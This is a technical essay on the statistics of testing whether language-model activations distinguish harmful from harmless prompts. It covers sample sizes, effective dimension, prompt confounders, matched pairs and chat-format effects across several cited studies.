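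If the auditor knows the direction, each activation reduces to a single score. With n prompts per group, the difference between the two groups' average scores has a standard deviation of √(2/n). Solving 2.487 × √(2/n) = 1 gives n = 12.4, which rounds up to 13. This assumes the auditor also knows the scores' spread and which group should score higher. Searching 4,096 dimensions takes about 35 times as many prompts as testing one known direction.

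A better general-purpose test wouldn't close that gap. Ramdas and colleagues proved that when all coordinates are independent with equal variance, no test can guarantee appreciably more power against a shift in an unknown direction. They also proved that MMD with a Gaussian kernel and the energy distance have the same power against a shift in the mean as the statistic U, which detects only mean shifts. The kernel's bandwidth doesn't affect this power as long as it is larger than the median heuristic's choice. For bandwidths close to that choice, they rely on simulations, which suggest the same.

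The number of prompts needed per group is proportional to the square root of the number of dimensions and inversely proportional to the squared separation between the groups. If all 4,096 coordinates varied equally, Lee and colleagues' 500 prompts per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a separation of about 0.96 standard deviations. With 100 prompts per group, the chance of detecting a separation of 1 standard deviation would be only 14%.

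### What the tests detect besides a shift in the mean

The guarantee that the energy distance and Gaussian MMD respond to any difference is much weaker in high dimension. Chakraborty and Zhang (2019), in *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions*, showed that when the dimension is very large, the ordinary energy distance detects only differences in the means and in the total variance (the sum of the coordinates' variances). This is because the distances between points cluster around typical values, which the means and total variances determine.

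Zhu and Shao (2019), in *Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension*, proved a similar result for permutation tests. If the squared distance between the means and the difference in total variance are both small compared with √d/n, the energy test and the Gaussian and Laplace MMD tests lose much of their power, and when n grows along with d, their power falls to their false-positive rate. With n = 500 prompts per group and d = 4,096 coordinates, √d/n is 0.13.

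Replacing straight-line distance with the sum of absolute differences between coordinates makes the test respond to any difference in the distribution of individual coordinates, such as a change from one cluster to two. But the test still has little or no power when every coordinate has the same distribution in both groups and only the relationships between coordinates differ.

With more prompts, a test can detect more kinds of difference. *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) shows how this depends on how fast the total number of observations, N, grows with the dimension, d. If N grows more slowly than √d, MMD detects differences in means and total variance. If N grows more slowly than d^1.5, MMD mainly detects differences in means and covariances. Detecting differences in higher-order features, such as skewness, requires faster growth. For d = 4,096, √d is 64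 and d^1.5 is about 262,000. These are growth rates and not cut-offs, but they suggest that a thousand prompts might reveal a change in how coordinates vary together and would be unlikely to reveal higher-order changes.

*Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (Gao and Shao, 2021) gives more encouraging results for data of moderately high dimension. Gao and Shao divide MMD by an estimate of its standard deviation and compare the result with the normal distribution, so the auditor doesn't need to shuffle labels. They show that this test can detect differences in means, variances, covariances and higher-order features when the dimension isn't too large for the sample. Whether activations count as moderately high-dimensional depends on how many of their coordinates vary appreciably and independently.

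### Effective dimension

A language model's coordinates are correlated, and a few of them vary far more than the rest. The effective dimension measures how much this matters. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the activations along their principal directions (the uncorrelated axes of variation), then

effective dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Many papers call this the participation ratio. It equals d when all directions have the same variance and 1 when all the variance is in a single direction.

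Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, measured effective dimension in small models trained from scratch, with 12 layers and 768 coordinates. It dropped to about 10 in the middle layers and rose to 70 or more at the last layer. Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, found a similar mid-layer dip in all eight models they studied, which had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) also reports a U-shaped profile across layers. Messenger's scanner reads a layer 40% to 80% of the way through the model, so it may well be reading near where effective dimension is lowest.

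Wider models don't necessarily have a higher effective dimension. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) compared 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters and found that the participation ratio, a measure of effective dimension, of two subspaces extracted from their activations did not rise with model width.

Other ways of counting give larger numbers. According to *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), the vectors that one layer of Llama adds to the residual stream cluster in about 500 to 800 of the 4,096 dimensions. This figure isn't directly comparable with Oskin's because it describes only one layer's contribution and counts principal directions without the formula above.

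Much of the variation between models comes from outlier coordinates. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activation values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the largest in Llama-3-8B were 30 to 40. In the middle layers of models with such extreme values, one or two principal directions accounted for 50% to 90% of the variance. In models whose activations grew gradually across layers, it took hundreds of directions to reach the same share. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) traced outliers to a fixed set of coordinates and to particular tokens, such as the first token and full stops. An auditor who reads activations at the final token may therefore miss them, depending on what that token is.

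A single direction with unusually high variance is enough to make the effective dimension small, as *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) points out. If one direction has 10% of the total variance, the effective dimension is at most 1/0.1² = 100, however many other directions there are.

### The example with a realistic effective dimension

When coordinates have unequal variances, the chance standard deviation of U becomes √(8S)/n, where S is the sum of the squared variances, λ₁² + λ₂² + …. An effective dimension of about 100, the same order as Oskin's last-layer figure, can make the test much easier or much harder than in the original example.

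Suppose first that 100 directions share the variance equally and the rest have almost none. If the groups differ by one standard deviation along one of the 100, the problem is the same as before with d = 100, and the auditor needs about 80 prompts per group. With an effective dimension of 10, as in the middle of Oskin's models, about 30 would be enough.

Now suppose that 4,095 coordinates have variance 1 and one outlier has variance 455, which is 10% of the total. The effective dimension is 98, almost the same as in the first case. But if the groups differ by one standard deviation along an ordinary coordinate, the outlier adds a lot of noise to U and nothing to the signal. The sum S rises from 4,096 to about 211,000, and the required n from 450 to about 3,200. The true figure is closer to 3,400, because the chance values of U don't follow a bell curve when one coordinate dominates.

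| Separation, in standard deviations | Known direction | 100 equal directions | 4,096 equal directions | 4,095 equal coordinates and one outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 310 | 1,800 | 14,000 |
| 1 | 13 | 80 | 460 | 3,400 |
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 115 | 860 |

The table gives the number of prompts needed per group for 80% power. To work out a sample size, an auditor therefore needs to know both the effective dimension and whether harmful and harmless prompts differ along high-variance or low-variance directions. Most of the theorems above don't cover the outlier case. Ramdas and colleagues assume that no small group of directions dominates the variance, and Yan and Zhang assume that the variance in every direction stays bounded as the dimension grows.

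These problems matter less for the large separations that Messenger reports. At the scanner's pass mark of 3.5 standard deviations, about 40 prompts per group would be enough with 4,096 equal directions, and about 280 with the outlier. Sample size becomes critical when the auditor is looking for a smaller effect, such as a partial loss of separation after further fine-tuning.

### Ways to need fewer prompts

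The most effective way to reduce the number of prompts needed is to choose a direction before the test. Using an earlier set of prompts, the auditor can subtract the mean activation on harmless prompts from the mean activation on harmful ones, then score new prompts along that direction. The new prompts must not include any from the earlier set, because fitting and measuring on the same prompts exaggerates the separation.

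A fitted direction contains noise from all 4,096 coordinates. In the original example, fitting on m prompts per group retains a fraction 1/(1 + 2d/m) of the squared separation. With 4,096 earlier prompts per group, that fraction is a third, so the new test needs about 37 prompts per group instead of 13. If the auditor has to collect new prompts for both steps, the best split uses about 325 per group to fit the direction and 325 to test it, for a total of 650, compared with the 450 that U needs without any fitting. Projection therefore reduces the number of new prompts needed when a suitable direction already exists, such as one from an earlier audit of the same model.

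Whitening rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance, which would remove the outlier problem. The classical version is Hotelling's T² test, which uses the inverse of an estimate of the full covariance matrix. For 4,096 coordinates, that matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. With fewer prompts than coordinates, the auditor can't invert it. With only slightly more, the inverse is so unstable that the test's power can fall to its false-positive rate. Ramdas and colleagues credit this result to Bai and Saranadasa.

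Dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation is safer and needs only 4,096 estimates. In the outlier example, it brings the number of prompts needed back to about 450. It works less well if the dominant direction is a mixture of many coordinates. In that case, the auditor could estimate the leading principal directions from a large pool of unlabelled prompts, which take little compute to run, and rescale those directions. A related method reduces the data to principal components before fitting a linear classifier, and *Classification of high-dimensional data with spiked covariance matrix structure* (2021) shows that under certain conditions its error rate approaches the best possible. But this method discards the low-variance directions, which contain the difference in the outlier example.

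A learned kernel, tuned on one part of the data and tested on the rest, extends the fitted direction to curved boundaries and clusters. It can easily detect some differences that a standard kernel would miss. For a plain shift in the mean, though, the best it can do is find the direction of the shift, which takes as many prompts as fitting a direction does.

An auditor who doesn't trust the median heuristic can run the test at several bandwidths and correct for the multiple tests. This uses every prompt for testing. With five bandwidths and the simplest correction, which tests each at the 1% level, the requirement in the original example rises from 450 to at most about 570. The extra prompts don't help if the difference is a shift in the mean, since the bandwidth then hardly affects power. They are more useful when the auditor suspects finer structure, such as several small clusters of harmful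 requests.

Classifier tests don't necessarily scale much worse with dimension, even though they have to learn a direction before measuring it. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016) found this in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing* for linear discriminant analysis, a classifier that draws a flat boundary between two groups with the same covariance, which they assumed was known. When the classifier is trained on half the data and its accuracy is measured on the other half, the number of samples n needs to grow with √d, where d is the number of dimensions, as it does for the best possible test.

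A test based on classifier accuracy needs more prompts than Hotelling's test by a constant factor. Their formulas imply a factor of about 2.5, but they overstate the variance of the two groups' average error rate by a factor of two. Correcting this lowers the factor to √π, or about 1.8, which means about 800 prompts per group in the original example. With that many prompts, the test would have 80% power even though the classifier would be right on only about 54% of held-out prompts. Part of the loss in power comes from scoring each answer only as right or wrong. *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression* (2018) shows that a test using a regression version of the same classifier has the same power as Hotelling's test against small shifts, while tests on accuracy have less.

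### What a non-significant result means

Suppose an auditor runs 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts through a model and the test finds no significant difference between their activations. If the activations had 4,096 equally variable coordinates and a true separation of one standard deviation, the test would miss the difference 86% of the time. The result is therefore very weak evidence that the model fails to distinguish the two kinds of request.

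To support that conclusion, the auditor needs an equivalence test, which drug regulators use to decide whether a generic drug behaves enough like the original. The null hypothesis is now that the two distributions differ by at least some margin θ, and rejecting it means concluding that they differ by less. The 5% error rate then limits the chance of wrongly declaring the groups equivalent, and a small sample makes it harder to show equivalence.

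Suppose an auditor tests a single known direction and decides that a separation below 0.5 standard deviations is negligible. The auditor would usually run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a separation of 0.5 or more and the other to rule out −0.5 or less. If the true separation is zero, the auditor needs 69 prompts per group for an 80% chance of passing both. If the direction is unknown among 4,096 equal ones, a similar test on the statistic U needs about 1,900 prompts per group.

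*Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) develops two equivalence tests for MMD itself, which can capture differences of any kind. One assumes that the estimate follows a normal distribution. It has good power, but it can produce too many false findings of equivalence when the margin or the sample is small. The other sets its threshold by resampling the data, which controls the error rate but reduces power.

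Both approaches have difficulty with activations. In the 4,096-dimensional example, a separation of 0.5 corresponds to an MMD of about 0.005. Even if the two distributions were identical, the biased estimate that Liu and Gandy build on would typically exceed 0.005 by chance unless each group had more than 70,000 prompts. An auditor with a few hundred prompts would do better to test equivalence along a direction chosen in advance and limit the conclusion to that direction.

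The auditor also has to justify the margin. Liu and Gandy suggest using the smallest difference that the test could detect with a chosen power. This is convenient, but the margin grows as the sample shrinks, so an audit with few prompts could declare equivalence about as easily as one with many. A better margin would be based on behaviour, for instance on the separation below which models in the same family stop refusing.

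## Does a significant difference show that the model recognises harm?

A significant difference doesn't by itself show that the model recognises harm, because even punctuation can produce one. AdvBench is a widely used list of 520 harmful requests, and Alpaca is a collection of general-purpose instructions that researchers often use as the harmless comparison. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) found that every AdvBench request ended in a full stop, while only 0.1% of the Alpaca instructions ended in any punctuation. A classifier that used only this difference separated the two sets almost perfectly. Llorente-Saguer therefore stripped the final punctuation before recording activations. An auditor who instead read the last token of each raw prompt would mostly be comparing full stops with ordinary words.

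### Why almost every comparison rejects

Statisticians call a variable like this a confounder, because it differs between the groups and also affects what the test measures. Suppose a model's activations carry no information about harm, but shift by 0.05 standard deviations along some direction for every extra word in the prompt. If the harmful prompts are six words longer on average, the groups will be 0.3 standard deviations apart. A two-sided test along that direction needs only about 175 prompts per group for an 80% chance of rejecting the null hypothesis.

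Real prompt sets differ in many ways. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 18 datasets of attacks, harmful requests and ordinary prompts, then trained a classifier to identify which dataset each prompt came from. Using only a model's activations, the classifier was right 89% of the time. Most datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so knowing a prompt's source was usually enough to tell whether it was malicious.

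An auditor can check for this problem by running the test on two harmless sets, such as Alpaca and Dolly, which both contain ordinary instructions. If their activations also differ significantly, a significant difference between harmful and harmless prompts is weak evidence that the model recognises harm.

Most studies of this question report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC is a rescaled version of the statistic used in the Mann–Whitney test, a two-sample test for single scores, so it can easily be converted into a p-value. With 150 prompts per group and a direction fixed in advance, any AUROC above about 0.57 is significant at the 5% level.

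### Running the test on an untrained model

If words and punctuation explain the difference, it should appear even in an untrained model. Maruyama and Pace tested this in *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, using 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. The developers of this open model published copies from throughout its training, starting with the randomly initialised one.

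Their harmful prompts came from BeaverTails, a dataset sorted by type of harm. They used seven categories: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. For each category, they took 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless ones from Alpaca, and subtracted the mean harmless activation at layer 15 from the mean harmful one. They then tested the resulting direction on about 150 new prompts of each kind.

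Maruyama and Pace found an AUROC of about 0.9 or higher at the earliest checkpoints, including near initialisation. They suspect that a few telltale words are responsible. An untrained model still gives every token its own random vector, and its attention layers, which combine information across tokens, start out averaging earlier tokens almost evenly. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the average records roughly which words the prompt contained.

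A language model then rewrote the test prompts with different vocabulary but the same meaning. Early AUROC fell to between about 0.6 and 0.8 in some categories, but for violence and privacy it stayed near its maximum even at initialisation. With 150 prompts per group, an AUROC of 0.6 still gives a p-value of about 0.003. A two-sample test would therefore give a significant result even for a model that has not learned to understand text.

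New harmful prompts from another dataset, MaliciousInstruct, also produced unexpectedly high values at some early checkpoints. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) had used OpenAI's GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of benchmark prompts while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". When Maruyama and Pace compared the original prompts with these cleaned versions, the pattern was more sensible. AUROC was only about 0.5 to 0.7 at initialisation and rose during training. High early values returned when they used paraphrased versions of the cleaned prompts, which no longer shared the originals' sentence structure.

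An untrained copy of the model therefore gives the auditor a baseline. Both tests will probably reject, so the auditor should compare the size of the separation in the two models. If the separation in the trained model is well above the baseline, the difference doesn't come entirely from which tokens the prompts contain. The rest could come from pretraining or safety fine-tuning, and it may not concern harm, since training also teaches a model about topic, grammar and tone.

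Shuffled labels are a much weaker control. Maruyama and Pace repeated their procedure 20 times with randomly shuffled training labels and got a mean AUROC of 0.51, so the procedure doesn't produce separation from random labels. Individual runs varied more at later checkpoints, so one shuffled run isn't enough to set a baseline. A permutation test already includes this control, but shuffling can't detect confounding because it breaks the labels' links with topic and style as well as with harm.

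### Testing the words instead of the activations

As a control, an auditor can also run the same test on word counts alone or on the input embeddings, which are the vectors that the model assigns to tokens before its first layer. If either separates the groups as well as the activations do, the activation test adds little information beyond the words themselves.

Wang and colleagues found that naive Bayes, a simple classifier, could usually tell harmful datasets from harmless ones with over 95% accuracy using only counts of words and short phrases. Probes on the last layer's activations exceeded 98%. Probes on the first layer of three models, where little processing has happened, still reached between 94% and 98%.

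The probes' high accuracy on familiar datasets was a poor predictor of their accuracy on new ones. Probes trained on Alpaca and ForbiddenQuestions, a set of harmful questions, correctly classified about 99% of held-out prompts from those sources. But they classified at most 15% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench as harmful, and for some models almost none.

Wang and colleagues trained probes on original harmful prompts and harmless ones from Alpaca or Dolly. The probes then labelled 63% to 92% of the cleaned, harmless versions of the harmful prompts as harmful. After GPT-4o paraphrased the cleaned versions of AdvBench and HarmBench, probes trained with Alpaca correctly labelled 83% to 100% of them harmless. The requests were harmless before and after paraphrasing, so the probes must have relied heavily on the benchmarks' sentence patterns.

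A request is harmful because of what its words mean, so harmful and harmless requests will nearly always use different words. A test on word counts can therefore tell them apart even if the activation difference isn't superficial. This control is more informative when the word-count test finds no difference but the activation test does, because the model must then have computed something that word counts miss.

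### Harmless prompts that sound harmful

XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. An auditor can use them as the harmless set to test whether words like "kill" explain the separation. Wang and colleagues report that their probes labelled 40% to 80% of these prompts harmful, while the main probes in Schwarz's *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) flagged at most 1.2%. The two studies used different classifiers, layers and ways of combining tokens, so a bad result on XSTest may be due to the probe rather than the model.

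JailbreakBench's harmless prompts are harder to tell from harmful requests because their topics and phrasing are similar. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, measured the effect of replacing routine harmless prompts with these. At each token of a prompt, they converted an intermediate layer's activation into a prediction of the next token and calculated the prediction's entropy, a measure of uncertainty, instead of testing the raw activation. They scored each prompt by how often the entropy moved in the direction typical of harmful prompts, which was down for Llama and Qwen and up for Gemma.

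The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. The routine harmless prompts came from UltraChat, which is a set of ordinary assistant conversations, and from the harmless part of WildJailbreak. The table gives the mean AUROC for each model.

| Model | Routine harmless prompts | JailbreakBench's harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.941 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.941 | 0.347 |
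| Gemma-7b | 0.759 | 0.436 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means the harmless prompts tended to score as more "harmful" than the harmful ones. On Llama, a StrongREJECT prompt scored higher than a harmless one only 9% of the time.

A two-sided test doesn't detect this reversal. With 100 prompts per group, AUROCs of 0.348 and 0.652 give the same p-value, about 0.0002. An auditor who looked only at the p-value could report that the model distinguishes harmful prompts even though the score ranks the two groups backwards.

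Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that their score reflects how a prompt is constructed rather than whether it is harmful. That seems right, but they did not compare the score with simple baselines such as prompt length, so the cause of the reversal is unclear. Some of the harmless labels are also debatable. For example, "Write an email that prompts a user for their login credentials" is labelled harmless but could easily be a phishing request. A reversal in one entropy score also doesn't imply that a test on full activations would behave the same way.

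### Matched pairs

The best way to control for topic and wording is to use matched pairs, where each harmful request has a harmless partner on the same subject and in a similar form. A pair might contrast deploying a piece of malware with analysing it during an authorised investigation. Schwarz had language models write candidate pairs, reviewed them by hand and kept 450.

For each of five models, Schwarz subtracted the mean activation on Alpaca prompts from the mean on AdvBench prompts, then applied the resulting direction unchanged to the main set of 70 pairs. Two text-only classifiers went through the same steps. The table compares their AUROC on broad benchmarks (AdvBench and XSTest) and on the pairs.

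| Classifier | Broad benchmarks | 70 matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, five models | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 |
| Word counts | 0.976 | 0.535 |
| Character sequences | 0.987 | 0.567 |

Matching removed much of the activations' apparent success. At the cut-off chosen on the benchmarks, the Llama direction flagged all 70 harmful requests but also 69 of the 70 harmless ones.

The text classifiers lost much more. With 70 prompts per group, an AUROC of 0.535 is well within chance, while even the weakest activation result, 0.701, gives a p-value below 0.0001. The activations therefore carried some information about the requested action that the word counts did not capture.

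However, the matching wasn't perfect. The character classifier ranked the harmful request above its partner in 49 of the 70 pairs, which would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 tries. An auditor who tests matched pairs should likewise compare each prompt with its partner, and a permutation test should swap labels only within pairs. Shuffling labels across all the prompts would ignore the matching and usually reduce the test's power.

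Schwarz also kept every score fixed and gave the harmful requests new harmless partners from the same category. In four of the five models, the real pairs were in the right order more often than the shuffled ones (p < 0.004), and the result for the fifth was borderline (p = 0.0504). This suggests that the scores depend on the specific topic as well as the requested action, because comparing a request with its own partner cancels out what the two share.

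Classifiers did much better when trained on matched pairs. Activation classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs from the main set, and text-only methods reached 0.865 to 0.955 across all the sets of pairs. When Schwarz compared the two kinds of prediction on the main set, activations gave no detectable improvement over text in any of the three models tested, despite their higher AUROC range. Language models wrote both halves of every pair and may have left traces of style that either kind of classifier could learn.

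### Adjusting for differences between prompts

Writing matched pairs takes work, and an auditor may already have a large collection of unmatched prompts. A conditional two-sample test tries to make the adjustment statistically. For each prompt, the auditor records covariates X, such as length and topic, along with the activation Y. The null hypothesis is that harmful and harmless prompts with the same covariates have the same distribution of activations:

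P(Y | X = x) = Q(Y | X = x) for every x

Suppose activations depend only on length, so that short prompts score 1 and long ones score 5. The auditor has one short and three long harmful prompts, and three short and one long harmless prompts. The harmful prompts average 4 and the harmless ones average 2, and with enough prompts in these proportions an ordinary test would find a significant difference. But harmful and harmless prompts of the same length score the same, so the null hypothesis conditional on length is true.

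When the covariates fall into a few categories, such as short and long prompts, the auditor can run a permutation test that shuffles labels only within each category. This works if prompts in the same category are alike in everything the auditor wants to adjust for. A category such as "over 20 words" might be too broad if its harmful prompts are still longer than its harmless ones.

Continuous covariates are harder to handle. Lee, Cha and Kim (2026), in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, proved that a test with a false-positive rate of at most 5% for every continuous distribution has at most 5% power against any alternative. No two prompts have exactly the same value of a continuous covariate, so an erratic enough relationship between covariates and activations could always explain the results. A useful test has to rule out such relationships, for instance by assuming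 that activations change smoothly with the covariates.

One way to build the test is to check whether the group label helps predict the activation once the covariates are known. The auditor predicts an activation score from the covariates, predicts the label from the same covariates, and checks whether the errors in the two predictions are correlated. If harmful prompts score higher than harmless prompts of similar length and topic, the errors will be positively correlated. Both predictions need to be accurate, or leftover effects of length and topic will look like effects of harm.

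Tests of this kind usually assume that the number of prompts in each group is random, but an auditor normally sets it in advance. Lee, Cha and Kim solve this by drawing random group sizes and discarding the surplus prompts. With 500 prompts per group, and at most a 5% chance that a given group has too few, their formula requires discarding 126 of the 1,000 prompts.

Their other method reweights the harmless prompts so that their covariate distribution matches that of the harmful ones. A harmless prompt with covariate value x gets the weight r(x), which is the frequency of x among harmful prompts divided by its frequency among harmless prompts. In the example, three-quarters of the harmful prompts are long but only one-quarter of the harmless ones are, so the long harmless prompt gets a weight of 3 and each short one gets a weight of ⅓. The reweighted harmless mean is (3 × 5 + 3 × ⅓ × 1)/4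 = 4, the same as the harmful mean.

The auditor can use these weights in a classifier test or in MMD. If V is a harmful prompt's covariates and activation taken together, W is the same for a harmless prompt, and r is the weight of W, then

MMD² = E k(V, V′) + E r r′ k(W, W′) − 2 E r k(V, W)

In practice the auditor has to estimate the weights, and errors in the estimates can produce false positives. Lee, Cha and Kim recommend estimating the weights on separate data, and they warn that the test can become unstable when some weights are very large.

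Both methods assume that any covariate value found in one group could also occur in the other. If all the harmful prompts come from AdvBench and all the harmless ones from Alpaca, an auditor can't adjust for source, because there are no harmless AdvBench prompts to compare with the harmful ones. The same problem arises with topic if only the harmful prompts mention explosives.

Choosing covariates also takes judgement. Adjusting for length removes an irrelevant difference between the samples, but adjusting for exact wording would also remove the difference in harmfulness, because the wording makes a request harmful. The auditor also can't adjust for anything they didn't record.

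### Differences that hold up on new sources

Language models do seem able to recognise harm. When Wang and colleagues asked three models whether prompts were safe, the models classified between 96.5% and 100% of them correctly on each of four datasets. The models evidently had the information, even though the probes did not detect it reliably.

Some probes also transfer well. After stripping the punctuation, Llorente-Saguer fitted directions on 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts in each of 12 small models. On average, the directions separated harmful prompts in HarmBench and JailbreakBench from Alpaca with an AUROC of about 0.96, and from XSTest with an AUROC of at least 0.975. These results and those of Wang and colleagues conflict less than they seem to, because Wang and colleagues measured accuracy at a fixed cut-off, which can collapse when scores shift between datasets, whereas AUROC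 depends only on how the prompts rank. The two studies also trained on different harmful prompts.

Fomin trained classifiers on all the datasets but one and tested them on the one left out. For Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC fell from 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation to 0.912, and the drop across four models ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. Testing on familiar sources had therefore inflated the earlier figures, but most of the separation remained. Fomin also found that 28% to 44% of the classifiers' most important features depended on particular datasets. However, *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) reports that those features do not causally account for the drop.

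Schwarz reports the most impressive transfer result. This experiment fitted a direction on about 3,000 requests from 43 harmful and harmless categories, rather than on AdvBench and Alpaca, and corrected for the covariance of the activations. Although none of the 70 matched pairs were used in training, the direction reached an AUROC of 0.945 to 0.974 on them in three models and ranked the harmful request above its partner in every pair. This result is hard to explain by topic alone. It also suggests that AdvBench and Alpaca gave poor results in large part because those two sources are narrow.

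Even good transfer doesn't show exactly what a probe has detected. David and Fomin added a short instruction after each prompt telling the model to classify it, which improved detection on unfamiliar datasets by up to about 4 AUROC points. In Llama and Gemma, asking for the meaningless classes "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign". They don't claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself.

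A difference that persists in matched prompts and in sources not used to find it is still good evidence that the model represents something related to harm, but it does not establish that the model uses that representation. Maruyama and Pace added their directions to the finished OLMo model's activations. Directions from the earliest checkpoints had separated the prompts well but did not reliably control refusals, while those from about 100,000 training steps onward had more predictable effects. Llorente-Saguer found that removing the refusal direction from copies of models changed AUROC by no more than 0.003, so a model can lose much of its tendency to refuse and keep almost all of the measured difference.

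## How much does the answer change with the prompts, layer and token position?

The、choice of prompts, layer and token position has little effect on whether a two-sample test rejects, because harmful and harmless prompts differ in so many ways, but it greatly affects the size of the separation. In Messenger's study, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a small open chat model, has a separation of 1.39 standard deviations, well below the scanner's pass mark of 3.5. When Lee and colleagues put their prompts in the model's chat format, its separation was between 6 and 7.

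### Two studies of the same model

The first row below is Messenger's measurement, and the rest are Lee and colleagues'. The last column applies the scanner's cut-offs, where below 2 is critical, 2 to 3.5 is a warning, and anything higher passes.

| Prompts | Format | Token | Separation | Scanner's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 matched pairs | Probably raw | Last | 1.39 | Critical |
| 500 harmful, 500 harmless | Raw | Last | 2.71 | Warning |
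| Same | Chat | Last | 6.16 | Pass |
| Same, in a separate check | Chat | Last | 7.12 | Pass |
| Same | Chat | Average of all tokens | 2.05 | Warning |
| Same | Chat | First | 0.26 | Critical |

Chat formatting adds markers to a request to show where the user's turn ends and the model's reply begins. The scanner probably read raw prompts, without these markers. Messenger mentions chat formatting only for the behavioural test, and the tool's PyPI documentation, *Activation-based Model Scanner*, describes feeding the prompt pairs through the model but doesn't mention chat formatting.

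Formatting seems to explain most of the gap. Lee and colleagues used the same prompts in both formats, and their result changed from 2.71 to between 6.16 and 7.12. That change is about three-quarters of the difference between Messenger's 1.39 and the 6.16 to 7.12 range.

The chat format likely matters for two reasons. First, a raw prompt can end in any word, and the last activation partly reflects that word, which adds variation unrelated to harm. In chat format, every prompt ends in the same marker. Second, the model may use the markers to work out how to respond. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (2025) argues that models' safety decisions rely too heavily on information gathered at these markers. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a linear boundary separates harmful from harmless content well at the tokens that introduce the assistant's reply, in models including Llama, Mistral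 and Gemma.

Chat formatting doesn't raise the separation of every model, though. Three models appear in both of Lee and colleagues' rankings, and formatting reverses their order:

| Model | Raw prompts | Chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B | 3.65 | 2.52 |
| Yi-1.5-9B-Chat | 3.08 | 5.08 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 2.72 | 6.16 |

An auditor therefore can't convert raw-prompt scores to chat scores with a fixed multiplier. Lee and colleagues compare scores only within one extraction protocol.

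That leaves the smaller gap between 1.39 and 2.71, which could have several causes:

- **Prompts.** Messenger's pairs share a topic or phrasing, which removes some of the irrelevant differences that make benchmarks easy to tell apart. The formula also ignores the pairing. If three harmful prompts score 2, 5 and 8 and their partners score 1, 4 and 7, every harmful prompt scores exactly 1 higher than its partner. But each group has a standard deviation of 3, so the separation is only 0.33.
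- **Layer.** Messenger searched only from 40% to 80% of the way through the model. On raw prompts, Lee and colleagues found an early peak for Mistral as well as a later one, so the best layer may lie outside that range. In chat format the peak was at layer 19 of 32, which is inside it.
- **Direction.** Messenger measured along the line joining the two group means. That line maximises the distance between the means, but not the distance in standard deviations, because high-variance coordinates can add noise. Lee and colleagues chose their direction differently.
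- **Chance.** Messenger's 95% interval for this model reaches 2.74, so the choice of 16 pairs could account for the remaining gap on its own.

Messenger also fitted the direction and measured the separation on the same prompts. That can't explain the low score, because it pushes separation upwards.

An auditor should normally use the chat format, since customers will use the model that way. Here, however, the higher score is more misleading, because Mistral complied with 95% of the harmful requests in Messenger's behavioural test and 84% of those in Lee and colleagues' test.

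### The SKIN-DEEP experiments

Lee and colleagues wanted to know whether activations could show how easily later training would undo a model's refusals. They studied 21 chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using different subsets for different experiments. They took 200 harmful prompts from AdvBench, 200 from HarmBench and 100 from BeaverTails. They matched these by length with 250 harmless prompts from Alpaca and 250 from OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations.

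To find a direction, they used contrastive principal component analysis. This looks for a direction v along which activations vary a lot in the chat model but little in its base model, by maximising

(variance along v in the chat model) − 100 × (variance along v in the base model)

The calculation pools all the prompts and ignores which ones are labeled harmful. Lee and colleagues used those labels only to choose the weight, picking 100 from eight values according to how well a probe classified held-out prompts.

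When the direction was fitted on half the prompts and tested on the other half, the separation was 3.23 for Llama-3.1-8B, 2.97 for Qwen-2.5-7B, 2.88 for Gemma-2-9B and 2.71 for Mistral-7B-v0.3, with 95% intervals extending about 0.2 to 0.3 on either side. The lowest separation across 14 models was 1.69. Separation was on average only 0.07 higher on the half used for fitting, so overfitting contributed little.

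PERMANOVA, the permutation test on distances between activations, was significant for all 16 models in the raw-prompt ranking, even after correction for testing many layers. A pass-or-fail result would therefore not distinguish these models, although their peak separations ranged from 2.44 to 4.51.

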